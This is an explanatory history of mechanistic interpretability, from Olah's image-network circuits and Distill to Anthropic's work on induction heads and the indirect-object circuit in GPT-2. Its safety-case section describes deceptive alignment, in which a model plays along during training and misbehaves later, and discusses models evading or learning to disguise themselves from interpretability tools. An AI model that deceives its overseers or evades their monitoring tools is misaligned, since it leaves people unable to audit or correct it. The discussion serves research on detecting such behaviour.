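# How mechanistic interpretability grew from a small project into a mainstream AI safety agenda

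## What is mechanistic interpretability, and what was it meant to do for AI safety?

Mechanistic interpretability is research that explains a neural network's behaviour in terms of the computations inside it. A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. Training on examples sets the numbers it multiplies by, so no programmer chooses them. Chris Olah, then at the AI company OpenAI, coined the field's name for his team's work on image-recognition networks, which the team began publishing in 2020. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe's *Mechanistic?* (2024), many of those who joined later did so because they believed that language models might endanger humanity and that a deeper understanding could reduce the danger.

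Anyone with a copy of a trained network can read every number in it but can learn almost nothing about how it works from the numbers alone. During training, the network produces an answer, a formula measures the error, and an algorithm adjusts each number slightly to reduce that error. After many rounds the network performs well, but nobody has decided what any particular number is for. Olah likes to say that such systems are "grown more than they are built", and Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, quotes him in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). Amodei compares training to growing a plant on a trellis, where the gardener sets the conditions but cannot predict the exact shape.

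Anthropic researchers used a closer comparison, with compiled software, when they gave the field its first explicit definition in 2021. A compiled program runs, but it no longer contains the names and comments that told human readers what each part does. A programmer who wants to understand it has to work backwards to something like source code.

### Neurons, features and circuits

The smallest unit is the neuron, which multiplies each of its inputs by a number, adds up the results, and passes on the total if it is positive and zero if it is not:

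activation = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The x's are the outputs of earlier neurons, the w's are the weights, and b is a constant that training also sets. The activation is the neuron's output on a given input. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a car-detecting neuron in the image network InceptionV1. Its activation is high when the picture contains a car, and a positive weight from an earlier window-detecting neuron raises that activation when there are windows in the upper part of the area the car neuron covers.

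A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as a curve at a particular angle. Researchers usually treat a feature as a direction in activation space, meaning a weighted combination of the neurons in one layer, though sometimes a single neuron is enough. A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. For example, the car detector and its inputs form a circuit that recognizes a car by detecting windows at the top and wheels at the bottom.

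Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Such neurons are a serious obstacle to interpretation, because if a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them combines 25 possible connections that nobody can examine separately. Olah and colleagues suspected that networks represent more features than they have neurons, which they called superposition. Researchers later built sparse autoencoders to separate these features.

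Most of the field now studies transformers, the type of network behind language models such as GPT-3. A transformer keeps a separate list of activations for each position in a text, and its attention heads move information from one position to another. For instance, certain heads help the model continue the sequence ABABA by moving information from a B that followed an earlier A to the final A, which helps the model predict B.

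A probe is a simple classifier, separate from the network, that a researcher trains on the network's activations to detect some property, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Saphra and Wiegreffe recall that, without proper controls, many probing methods seemed to extract more from random representations than from trained ones.

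### Three ways to study a model

In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), the safety researcher Evan Hubinger describes an "auditing game" that Olah's team at OpenAI used to measure its progress. In one case, someone has altered an image network so that it labels any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle.

A behavioural test feeds the network pictures and records the labels, so it catches the fault only if the test set includes a picture of a dog and a cat together. A saliency map shows which parts of an input most affect the output. Given such a picture, it would presumably highlight both animals, but the investigator must already have the picture, and the map does not show what rule the network applies. Someone who reverse engineers the network starts from the weights and looks for the connection from dog and cat features to the rifle label. The auditing game requires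 this approach, because the auditor is allowed to use interpretability tools but not to look at the misclassified pictures.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes the aim of reverse engineering a neural network as a complete specification of its computation, potentially as explicit as pseudocode. By Hubinger's account, Olah accepted that the result might be as long as the entire Linux kernel but thought people could still understand it. The method produces falsifiable claims, because someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when the weights change. Olah and colleagues acknowledged that a true statement about a circuit covers far less than a statement about what the whole model does.

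### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

Olah chose the word "mechanistic" to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, which other researchers had begun to doubt. Researchers now use the word much more broadly, and Saphra and Wiegreffe identify four current uses.

| Sense | What counts | An example inside | An example outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Work that finds causal steps inside the model between input and output | Changing a neuron's activation and measuring how the answer changes | A probe with no causal test |
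| Broad technical | Any work that describes a model's activations or weights | A probe with no causal test | Tests of inputs and outputs alone |
| Narrow cultural | Any work from the community that grew up around circuits and AI safety | An alignment researcher's forum post on attention heads | A computational linguist's causal study of neurons |
| Broad cultural | All interpretability research in AI, above all on language models | A computational linguist's causal study of neurons | AI research with no interpretability aim |

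The narrow cultural sense depends on who the researchers are. Saphra and Wiegreffe sort papers by whether the lead authors entered through the safety community or through computational linguistics, where researchers had studied the internals of language models for years. This can produce odd results. For example, a 2022 guide by Neel Nanda, a prominent researcher in the field, listed activation patching as mechanistic but listed the paper he credited with the technique as non-mechanistic. Activation patching copies an internal activation from one run of a model into another to test whether it causes a behaviour.

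Any figure for the field's size or growth therefore depends on which sense of "mechanistic interpretability" it uses. The causal sense is the strictest, but *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) notes that the field does not enforce it. Some researchers would also require a full causal path from input to output, which Saphra and Wiegreffe say would exclude most early work in the field. The broad cultural sense includes researchers who do the same work as before but now call it mechanistic interpretability.

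### The safety case, claim by claim

In 2019 Olah had four uses in mind, which Hubinger lists in his order of importance: auditing a model before release; designing models deliberately instead of by trial and error; giving a model feedback on both its answer and how it reached it; and building "microscopes", models that people would study for what they had learned about the world but never allow to act in it. Three years later, Neel Nanda (2022), then at Anthropic, collected nineteen uses in *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability*, ranging from better regulation to easier cooperation between rival developers. One entry was the suggestion that the field might not need a theory of impact, since understanding black boxes would almost certainly help. A small discussion group rated help for other safety research highest, followed by auditing for deception, and rated cooperation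 lowest. Nanda warned readers not to take the ratings seriously, and later said that the post had taken him between one and three hours. It still became a standard reference, and the best-known attack on the safety case for interpretability, *Against almost every theory of impact of interpretability* (2023), began as a critique of it.

The uses differ greatly in how much understanding they require. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) discuss how much is needed for monitoring, auditing, prediction and formal guarantees. The most explicit scale is an earlier one by Hubinger (2022), who sets out eight levels in *A transparency and interpretability tech tree*. His main distinction is between best-case understanding, which means picking a part of the model and working out what it does, and worst-case understanding, which means answering a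 question about the whole model, such as whether it contains a certain kind of computation anywhere.

Finding the cause of a failure requires the least understanding, because the researcher already has an input on which the model went wrong and needs to understand only the parts involved. Hubinger thought in 2022 that existing circuit work only needed to be scaled up to give a good understanding of most of a model's important parts. He also thought that success at this level would do little directly to make AI safe, though it might speed up other work.

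Auditing a model before release requires much more. Amodei hopes for a "brain scan" with a high probability of catching a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power and weaknesses that let users bypass safeguards. To approve a model, an auditor has to know that no part of it contains anything dangerous, including the parts nobody has interpreted. This is worst-case understanding, the fourth of Hubinger's levels. Even at this level, he assumes that the model is not trying to evade the tools. Olah attached the same condition to his hopes for auditing.

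The case for looking inside a model is strongest for deception, because behaviour is poor evidence of it. Amodei compares a behavioural test for deceit to asking a suspected terrorist whether he is one. The most serious worry is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training because it is playing along, and might misbehave only in situations that testers cannot easily simulate. Nanda and Hubinger appear to disagree about how hard this is to detect. Nanda considers it much easier than a full audit, since a researcher might find a deceptive circuit by looking at random parts of the model. Hubinger puts reliable detection at level seven on his eight-level scale.

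Both can be right, because finding one recognisable circuit is enough to raise the alarm, but failing to find one proves little until the tools cover the whole model and work even when the model is evading them. Hubinger points out that a model might defeat a partial search simply by rarely thinking about deception. This also weakens the audit, since tools that work only on honest models cannot be used to show that a model is honest.

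Guarantees about a model's behavior require the most from interpretability. One kind would state that a model will never do a certain thing on any input, which would require a complete and faithful description of the model. Another kind would come from rewarding the model during training when interpretability tools find nothing wrong, until they stop finding anything. The danger is that training hides the fault from the tools instead of removing it. Hubinger therefore asks for tools that stay accurate when developers train against them, and reported in 2022 that progress on even the easiest version of this problem was "essentially nonexistent".

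Nanda's discussion group disagreed about whether to use interpretability tools during training. He preferred to keep them for checking finished models, arguing that a model would then get no feedback on how its internal states look from outside and so could not learn to disguise them. Others wanted to use the tools in training, where they might steer the model away from deception before it became skilled enough to hide. Nobody had the evidence to settle the question, which matters because a tool that developers have trained against may no longer be useful for audits.

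### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Some of the people who fund AI safety work, and many who choose careers in it, compare problems by a test that came out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited money and time. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Importance, neglectedness, tractability* puts it as three questions: how much better the world would be if the problem were solved, how solvable it is, and how neglected. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, credits the first version to Open Philanthropy, a large funder. In quantitative form the three factors multiply:

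good done per extra person = (good done per share of the problem solved) × (share solved per proportional increase in resources) × (proportional increase in resources per extra person)

The middle factor is tractability, which *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* defines as the percentage of a problem that doubling the resources would solve. This might be 10 per cent or more where progress is easy and 1 per cent where it is slow. The last factor is neglectedness. One newcomer adds 5 per cent to the workforce in a field of 20 people, but only 0.05 per cent in a field of 2,000.

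Around 2020, importance looked very high to anyone who accepted the movement's premises. Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations* reports that in 2016, 80,000 Hours rated risks from AI over a thousand times more promising than health in developing countries. But that score was for AI risk as a whole. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* explains that people can also use the test to compare projects within one area. In that comparison, interpretability shared in the importance of AI risk only to the extent that its theories of impact held.

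The evidence that mechanistic interpretability was neglected is indirect. *Zoom In* had six authors, all at OpenAI, and invited readers to join the project through a chat channel. Olah told Hubinger in 2019 that plenty of easy discoveries remained, and that academic machine learning gave little career credit for making them. Whether the field was neglected also depends on what "mechanistic" means, because work on circuits was scarce but work on the insides of networks in general was not. Computational linguists had run a popular workshop on the internals of language models since 2018, and their main association gave interpretability its own conference track in 2020.

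Tractability was the main uncertainty. Olah told Hubinger that one of his biggest differences from others in AI safety was his belief that very strong interpretability was possible at all. He had noticed that better image networks had clearer features, with InceptionV1 easier to interpret than its predecessor AlexNet, and he expected the trend to continue until models reached roughly human ability and began to form concepts alien to people. The published support was limited. Olah and colleagues called their evidence that the same features recur across networks anecdotal, and said they had only begun to explore a single vision model. The easy discoveries also came from studying individual parts, at the bottom of what became Hubinger's scale, while most of the importance lay in audits and guarantees near the top. A funder who multiplied the three factors in 2020 was therefore combining the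 tractability of studying parts with the importance of audits and guarantees.

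## How did the work begin at Distill and OpenAI, and why was it an unusual bet?

The work began with pictures of what image networks respond to. In 2015 researchers at Google released DeepDream, a program that makes surreal images by changing a picture until it strongly activates a network's neurons. Olah, then at Google Brain, was the second author of the announcement. He had no university degree. In 2012 he had taken a Thiel Fellowship, which pays gifted young people to go straight into research or business, according to Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours in his interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks* (2021). In a second interview, *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree* (2021), Olah recalled that the adults around him accepted his plans only after he had the fellowship's $100,000.

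He and his colleagues went on to develop feature visualization, which uses the same trick as a research tool. The researcher picks one neuron, starts from an image of random noise, and calculates how a small change in each pixel would affect the neuron's activation. A program then changes all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats the step many times:

new image = old image + step size × (∂ activation / ∂ image)

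The alternative is to run thousands of photographs through the network and look at the ones that activate the neuron most. But if those photographs all show dogs on lawns, the neuron might be responding to the grass. With feature visualization, everything in the final image is there because it raised the activation, so the method separates cause from correlation. Olah's team often used these images to label neurons, much as a programmer names variables.

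By 2018 Olah was connecting this research to the control of AI systems. In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, published that year, he and several coauthors proposed giving a model feedback on how it reached its answer, and warned that the model might learn to fool the people giving the feedback. Hubinger quotes the article in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*.

Much of what Olah tried in these years failed. He told Wiblin that an approach based on topology worked only for trivial networks, and that compressing a network's activations into fewer dimensions had not worked well for him either. He settled on an approach he called "almost stupidly simple", which was to find out what each neuron does and then how the neurons connect.

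Chris Olah first tried to explain neurons by their weights in 2018, and at OpenAI he led a team called Clarity that took this further. According to Olah and colleagues, Gabriel Goh found the first wiring pattern that recurred in different parts of a network, Nick Cammarata traced much larger circuits, and Ludwig Schubert analysed an unexpected family of neurons. Michael Petrov and Shan Carter helped build the tools. *Zoom In* had six authors, and five of them were among the six who wrote a major follow-up ten months later. In 2021 Wiblin used ten as a rough figure for the number of people doing this kind of work.

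### Three claims that could turn out false

*Zoom In* opened the Circuits thread, a series of short articles and commentaries that ran from March 2020 to April 2021 in Distill, an online journal that Olah had helped found. Olah and colleagues built the essay around what they called three speculative claims about neural networks. They took the format from Theodor Schwann, who made three claims about cells in 1839. Two of those claims survive in modern biology, but the third was badly wrong.

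The first claim was that features are the basic units of neural networks and that people can understand them. Many researchers doubted this, and some held that image networks respond mainly to texture or to patterns people cannot see, and that others had misread the neurons that seemed to detect objects. Olah and colleagues replied that after thousands of hours studying individual neurons, they found the typical one understandable. The claim would fail if careful study left most neurons unexplained, or if supposed curve detectors turned out to respond to something else.

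The second claim was that the weights connecting features form circuits, which people can read as algorithms. Researchers could test this by predicting the effect of changing the weights or by building a working copy of the circuit.

The third claim, universality, was that similar features and circuits form in different networks. Olah and colleagues had seen the same curve detectors in four well-known image networks, and some simple features also appeared in networks trained on pictures of places instead of objects. This evidence was anecdotal. For stronger evidence, they would have to show that the features were the same and not merely correlated, since a fur detector and a dog-body detector would often be active together even though they detect different things. They would then have to find the same weights between those features in each network.

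Circuits research could continue if universality proved false, but it would be worth much less. If the claim held, researchers might compile something like a periodic table of visual features and use it on every new model. Otherwise, they would have to study a few important models one at a time and hope developers stopped replacing them every year. In the 2021 interview, Olah stated the claim more confidently than the essay had, saying that different networks were "literally learning the same weights".

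### A curve detector from the weights up

Curve detectors were a good test case because they lie between features that nearly everyone accepted, such as edge detectors, and features that many doubted, such as detectors for ears or faces. The team most closely studied a set of them in an early layer of InceptionV1. Each responds to a curve with a radius of about 60 pixels at a particular angle, and together they cover every angle.

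Image networks apply the same neuron at every position in the picture. A curve detector takes its input from a grid of 5 × 5 positions around its own, and at each position it receives the activations of many kinds of earlier neuron. Its activation is therefore

activation = max(0, Σₖ Σₚ wₖ(p) · aₖ(p) + b)

where k stands for the kind of earlier neuron, p for one of the 25 positions, aₖ(p) for that neuron's activation there, and wₖ(p) for the weight on it. For each kind of earlier neuron there are 25 weights, which a researcher can print as a small picture.

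A curve detector's most important inputs are simpler curve detectors in the previous layer. The weights from earlier detectors tuned to the same angle are positive along an arc shaped like the curve, and slightly negative or zero around it. Each short piece of curve along the arc that points the right way therefore adds to the detector's total input. The weights from earlier detectors tuned to the opposite angle are negative along the arc, so a curve that bends the wrong way lowers the total. The detector for the next angle has the same pattern of weights, rotated.

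Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that these neurons detect curves. Feature visualization produced curves, and the photographs that activated the neurons most contained curves at the expected angle. The neurons responded to artificial curves but only weakly to straight lines and sharp corners. When the researchers rotated a picture, one detector gradually stopped responding as its neighbour became active. The researchers could read the weights as a method for finding curves, and later neurons used the output to detect circles and spirals.

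The last argument was that people could build the curve detectors by hand. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) set the weights of an artificial network using only their understanding of the algorithm. Its neurons responded to synthetic curves of many sizes and angles approximately as the trained ones did. This is the strongest evidence in the thread, because a researcher can mistake unimportant patterns in the weights for the algorithm, but a copy built on that mistake would probably not work.

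The explanation still had gaps. Many smaller weights had no known purpose, and the tests could not rule out that the neurons also responded to some rare and quite different image. People would also expect an image network to detect shapes as simple as curves.

Two other findings were harder to predict. Schubert's neurons, called high-low frequency detectors, respond when one side of a patch has fine detail and the other is smooth, as at the edge of an object in front of a blurred background. Olah said he had never heard anyone predict them. The team also traced a circuit for dogs' heads through four layers. One pathway detects heads facing left and another detects heads facing right. Each suppresses the other, and both feed neurons that respond to heads facing either way. The researchers were surprised that training had produced something so orderly, since a network could have recognized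 dogs' heads from a jumble of eyes, fur and snouts.

### The cat-and-car neuron

Polysemantic neurons were the main evidence against a simple version of the first claim. One neuron responded to cat faces, car fronts and cat legs. In 2020, Olah and colleagues interpreted it as having several unrelated meanings, rather than responding to something that cats and cars have in common, because feature visualization produced whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, with no sign of a shared property. Researchers revisited this interpretation in 2026.

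A car detector that responds to windows above wheels gave Olah and colleagues a clue to why some neurons mix unrelated features. The detector is a clean feature in its own layer, but in the next layer the network spreads the car signal over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. The clean car neuron showed that the network could already tell cars from dogs, so they concluded that the mixing was "in some sense, deliberate".

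The team explained superposition as a way to save neurons. A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. A network can therefore store extra features, though they interfere with each other somewhat. The interference does little harm if the features rarely occur together. For example, a picture with a dog in it usually has no car in the same spot. This was a plausible account of a few observations, and the team had no way yet to undo the mixing. They hoped that someone would find a way to "unfold" a network into clean features, or train one that did not mix them.

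### Why this was an odd way to do research

Most interpretability research at the time looked for simple explanations of a whole network's behaviour, and saliency maps were a popular kind. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), by Julius Adebayo and colleagues, tested them by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers and drawing the maps again. A map that reflects what the network has learned should then change completely. Some methods passed, but others produced maps that hardly changed and looked much like the output of a simple edge detector, which involves no trained network. A person could find such a map convincing and learn nothing about the model.

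Olah's own criticism of saliency maps was that it is very hard to say rigorously which parts of an image "matter" to a function as complicated as a neural network. He thought it might make more sense to judge the maps by whether they help people predict what a model will do. But he wanted to judge work on circuits by whether its statements about the network are true.

This put his team at odds with machine learning researchers, who wanted a standard benchmark to score interpretability methods, and with human-computer interaction researchers, who wanted experiments with users. Olah and colleagues thought the field did not yet agree on what it was studying and was borrowing standards from its neighbours. They preferred to study a network as a biologist studies an organism. Olah told Wiblin that a single number can hide almost everything important, and pointed to Anscombe's quartet, four datasets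 that have the same averages and spread but look completely different when graphed.

The argument is reasonable for a young science, and the hand-built curve detectors show that researchers can test a claim without a benchmark. But a method that describes a circuit correctly may not be the best way to solve a practical problem, and without benchmarks, nobody had to compare circuits with a simpler baseline.

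Researchers earned career credit mostly by publishing conference papers that beat the previous best score, so the Clarity team's work earned little. The team spent its time studying one image network from 2014 and writing long web articles full of diagrams that readers could manipulate.

According to the encyclopedia entry *Distill (journal)*, Google, OpenAI, DeepMind and Y Combinator Research set up Distill in March 2017, with Carter, Olah and Arvind Satyanarayan as editors-in-chief. Hubinger describes it as an "adapter" that had peer review and the other trappings of an academic journal so that universities would give credit for explanations and visualizations. Distill's editorial team (2018) said it was content to run a small journal if the articles were outstanding. The publishing blog The Scholarly Kitchen called the launch overhyped and noted that most of the authors worked for Google.

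The small circle around Distill made independent judgement difficult. The editors had social ties to many authors and sometimes had to bring in outsiders to decide on an article. The Clarity team's leader had helped found the journal and was still an editor when the team published its main results there. Publication in Distill was therefore weaker evidence of outside approval than it looked. The results could still be right, and anyone could download InceptionV1 to check them.

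### The case to safety researchers, and the replies

Few people in AI safety knew Olah's reasons for the work until Hubinger set them out in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* in November 2019. Olah confirmed in the comments that the summary was accurate, but credited the ideas to a wider community around Distill.

Olah also pitched interpretability as a way to recruit researchers. He thought it would suit those who could not afford to train the largest models, since studying a trained model costs much less. He hoped to attract neuroscientists and systems biologists, who already knew how to study complicated circuits and would find experiments far easier on a computer. He also expected it to appeal to people who liked traditional science and were tired of chasing benchmark scores.

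One worry was that a better understanding of AI would help companies build more powerful systems. Hubinger reports that Olah accepted this, but argued that understanding would speed up progress only if it became a better way to design models than trial and error, in which case developers would also know much more about what they were building. Olah added in the comments that trial and error was so far ahead that the safety benefits would probably come first. This implied that his second use for interpretability, designing models deliberately, was a long way off.

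Wei Dai, a longtime participant in debates about AI safety, asked what it would mean for a readable version of a network to be "faithful", and whether anyone had tried to make one for a toy network with a hundred neurons. Speaking for himself, Goh replied that the readable version should be able to replace the original without losing accuracy. He said the team was working towards this on "a fairly sophisticated vision model". By that standard, the curve detectors were a replacement for one small part of the model.

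When Olah and colleagues published *Zoom In* a few months later, Hubinger recommended it to safety researchers as a set of concrete, testable claims on which they might build a field. Daniel Filan, also a safety researcher, was more doubtful. In a later review of Hubinger's post, he wrote that the team had inspected weights and neurons by hand, which he did not expect to scale. He also questioned the hope that better models would be easier to understand, because even if a model used concepts that are simple for people, recovering them from its wiring could still be very hard, as it is for neuroscientists who study the brain. Filan thought the research promising, but said the public evidence could not convince readers unwilling to defer to the optimists.

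Olah faced the same objections in the 2021 interview. He said that the largest circuit anyone had carefully understood had about 50,000 parameters, while the largest language models had hundreds of billions. He had several reasons for hope besides the clearer features of stronger models. Repeated patterns could save a lot of work, as rotational symmetry had done in the curve circuits by making the problem about 50 times simpler. Researchers might also find larger structures, comparable to tissues in the body, and examine closely only the parts that mattered for safety. If the stakes were high enough, society could pay a thousand people to audit a model. He was less keen on having AI systems do the work, partly because he wanted people to understand the models and partly because this approach would combine several immature ideas.

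A 50-fold reduction is large, but the gap he described was a factor of several million. This kind of symmetry is also most natural in images, where a curve can appear at any angle, and nobody yet knew whether language had anything similar.

Wiblin then pointed out that neuroscience still cannot explain the brain, despite having had far more researchers and many decades. Olah took this seriously, but replied that neuroscientists can record only a few neurons at a time, while someone studying an artificial network can see every activation and weight. Image networks may also have 10,000 times fewer distinct neurons than a comparable biological network, because they reuse the same neuron across the whole picture. These advantages make it easier to collect data, but they do not answer Filan's concern about making sense of the data afterwards.

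Olah thought the work could be useful even if it only partly succeeded. The best outcome would be to understand everything in a powerful model. If that proved impossible, researchers might understand one crucial part, such as whether the model was manipulating someone. Failing that, they could still catch some problems some of the time and learn how common such problems were as models improved. His more modest aim for circuits was to show that people could understand neural networks at all. He recalled that a colleague he respected had told him years earlier that all interpretability research was "bullshit", and said such doubts were one reason for working so rigorously on small pieces.

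In March 2021, the team published a study of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. The study, the team's last big project at OpenAI, reported neurons that respond to an idea in several forms, such as one that responds to pictures of Spider-Man, drawings of him and his written name. This suggested that written words might confuse the model, and when the researchers stuck a note reading "iPod" on an apple, CLIP classified it as an iPod. Olah valued the result mainly because a claim about neurons had led to a prediction about the model's behaviour. He also said he knew of no compelling case so far in which interpretability had helped to improve a model.

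### The end of Distill and the move to Anthropic

According to *Curve Circuits*, Distill's open chat workspace, which hosted the circuits channel, had more than 600 members by January 2021. Six months later, the journal's editorial team announced in *Distill Hiatus* (2021) that it would take a one-year break, which might become permanent.

The editors were volunteers, and several had burned out. They sometimes spent 50 hours or more improving a single article and then had to decide whether to accept it. Readers accused them of using the journal to promote themselves, so they held back some of their own articles that they thought were worth publishing.

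The editors had also stopped believing in the idea behind the journal. They had hoped it would win academic respect for this style of research, and by their own account it had not. They now thought that open-minded institutions would take a good article seriously wherever it appeared, and that conservative ones would not be swayed by a journal like Distill. The effort and the rare mix of scientific and design skills required kept people from writing such articles. The editors recommended that most authors publish their work themselves.

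Olah had already left OpenAI, where he led the interpretability team until December 2020. He then joined several colleagues in starting Anthropic, which 80,000 Hours described as "a new $100 million research company". There he built another interpretability team, this time to study large language models.

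## What did the first circuit studies of language models show?

Olah's new team published its first results in December 2021 on its own website, Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, because Distill was on hiatus. The methods Olah had used on image networks did not carry over directly to transformer language models. Image networks had nothing like attention heads, and the team had little success finding neurons with a clear meaning in language models.

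Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, therefore started with small transformers that had at most two layers and only attention heads. By comparison, GPT-3 has 96 layers and alternates attention heads with layers of neurons (MLP layers).

### The residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a list of numbers. Each layer computes an output from these lists and adds it to them. The list at each position is therefore a running total of the token's original numbers and everything earlier layers have added. Elhage and colleagues called this total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts it into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. A higher logit means a more probable token.

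Descriptions of transformers usually join the outputs of all the heads in a layer before multiplying them by a matrix. Elhage and colleagues showed that this gives the same result as running each head alone and adding up the outputs. For position i, one head adds

hᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · W xⱼ

where xⱼ is the residual stream at position j, Aᵢⱼ is the share of attention the head gives to that position, and W is a matrix that determines what it copies from there. Researchers can study where a head gets its information separately from what it does with the information, and can calculate how much each head contributes to a logit.

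A transformer with no layers can only predict the next token from the current one, such as "Obama" after "Barack". One layer of attention heads adds rules that link an earlier token, the current token and the next. Because a head cannot treat these three tokens as a unit, one that makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must also make the mistaken "keep … in bay" more likely.

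Even this simple model was hard to understand in full. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the table that describes what one head copies has 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compared their understanding to that of someone who knows how to query a huge database. They understood the algorithm, but nobody could keep all the contents in mind.

### An induction head, step by step

In a two-layer model, heads in the second layer can use what heads in the first layer have written. The most important result of this is the induction head, which continues repeated patterns. On the sequence A B A B A, it works as follows:

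1. A head in the first layer copies information about each token to the position after it. The second and fourth positions, which both hold B, now also carry the information "the token before me was A".
2. At the fifth position, the induction head in the second layer forms a query from the current token, A.
3. It compares this query with a key at every earlier position. The keys come from the information about preceding tokens, so the second and fourth positions match and receive most of the attention.
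4. The head copies the token it finds there, B, and raises the logit of B as the next token.

A one-layer model cannot do this because its keys contain no information about the preceding token. The rule works for any A and B, including pairs the model never saw in training.

Elhage and colleagues tested this with a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, so ordinary knowledge of language would not help. The induction heads still attended to the right tokens. The team also checked the weights for the two matrices the theory predicts, one that matches identical tokens and another that copies them. All the induction heads in the model had both.

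The main weakness was that the analysis left out MLP layers, which hold two thirds of the parameters in a standard transformer. Many attention heads also interact with those layers, so Elhage and colleagues estimated that their method could explain less than a third of a normal model.

### Do induction heads explain how models learn from context?

Language models predict later parts of a text better than earlier parts, because they have more preceding text to use. This improvement is one meaning of "in-context learning". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) proposed that induction heads might account for most of the improvement, even in large models. The paper measured the improvement by comparing the average prediction error at the 500th token with the error at the 50th. It covered 34 models, the largest with about 13 billion parameters.

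In models with more than one layer, the gap between the two errors rose abruptly early in training, from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (a unit of prediction error), and then stayed there. The rise happened between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, and induction heads formed in the same window. One-layer models developed neither induction heads nor much in-context learning.

Matching timing does not prove causation, so the team changed the design of some models. In the new design, each key mixed information from the current token and the one before it, which made induction possible even in a one-layer model. One-layer models then learned from context, and deeper models began to do so earlier in training.

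The most direct test was to remove heads from trained models. In small models with only attention heads, almost all in-context learning seemed to come from the induction heads. Removing them also hurt small models with MLP layers, but the effect was harder to interpret because the heads and neurons interact.

Olsson and colleagues had no such experiments for their full-scale models. For some of these they also had only 15 snapshots from training, which makes a match in timing less impressive. They graded their own evidence:

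| Claim | Small models, attention only | Small models with MLP layers | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads cause some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads cause most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The evidence for large models included examples of individual heads. One head in a 40-layer model passed the random-token test and also helped to translate between English, French and German, by attending to the word in the earlier sentence that should be translated next. This suggests that induction heads can match meanings as well as exact tokens, but a few examples cannot show how much of a model's in-context learning these heads explain. Olsson and colleagues also offered a rival explanation, that models may learn at this point in training to combine heads across layers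 in general. This would produce induction heads along with other mechanisms that account for much of the in-context learning.

Later experiments extended the causal evidence to somewhat larger models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) removed all the induction heads from models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters and tested them on artificial token sequences. The two smaller models dropped to chance performance, while the largest did much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads lowered performance only slightly. Induction heads are especially well suited to such sequences, so the result does not show how much they matter in ordinary text.

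### Activation patching and the sentence about Mary and John

Ablation means removing a component from the network. The simplest way is to set the component's output to zero, but later parts of the network may rely on its usual output, so the model can fail for reasons unrelated to the task.

Activation patching is more precise. A researcher runs the model on two inputs that differ in one respect, such as a name, and saves the activations from the first run. During the second run, they replace one component's activation with the saved one and measure how the answer changes. A large change means the component carries information about the difference. Jesse Vig and colleagues had already used this method in 2020 to study gender bias in language models.

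Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, used a version of it to explain how GPT-2 small, a model with 144 attention heads in 12 layers, completes sentences in which one person gives something to another. For example, the right completion of "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary", the indirect object. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the other name 99.3 per cent of the time, and the average difference across all the sentences was 3.56.

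The team worked backwards from the answer. Instead of patching a head's whole output, they patched only its effect along a chosen path, using activations from sentences with three unrelated names. They first looked for heads that affect the logits directly and found some that copy names. They then looked for the heads that determine which name these copy, and so on back to the start of the sentence. The circuit works roughly like this:

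1. Some heads detect that "John" has appeared twice and record where.
2. A second group uses this to turn the name-copying heads away from "John".
3. The name-copying heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and raise its logit.

The full circuit has 26 heads of seven kinds, some of which surprised the researchers. Two heads lower the logit of the right name, possibly to limit the loss from confident mistakes. Induction heads in this circuit help to record the position of the first "John" instead of predicting the next word. When the team disabled all the main name-copying heads, the gap between the logits shrank by only 5 per cent, because backup heads took over.

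To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output on three-name sentences. The circuit alone reproduced 87 per cent of the original gap between the logits. This percentage measures the circuit's faithfulness, or how closely it matches the whole model on its own.

The circuit did worse on completeness. If it includes everything the model uses, disabling some of its heads should have the same effect on the circuit as on the whole model. This held for random sets of heads, but a targeted search found sets for which the circuit and the model differed by up to 3.09, almost as much as the original gap. A simpler circuit without the backup heads was about as faithful as the full one, so testing faithfulness alone could not reveal that heads were missing. The team also did not study the MLP layers, although the model failed at the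 task when they disabled every MLP layer except the first.

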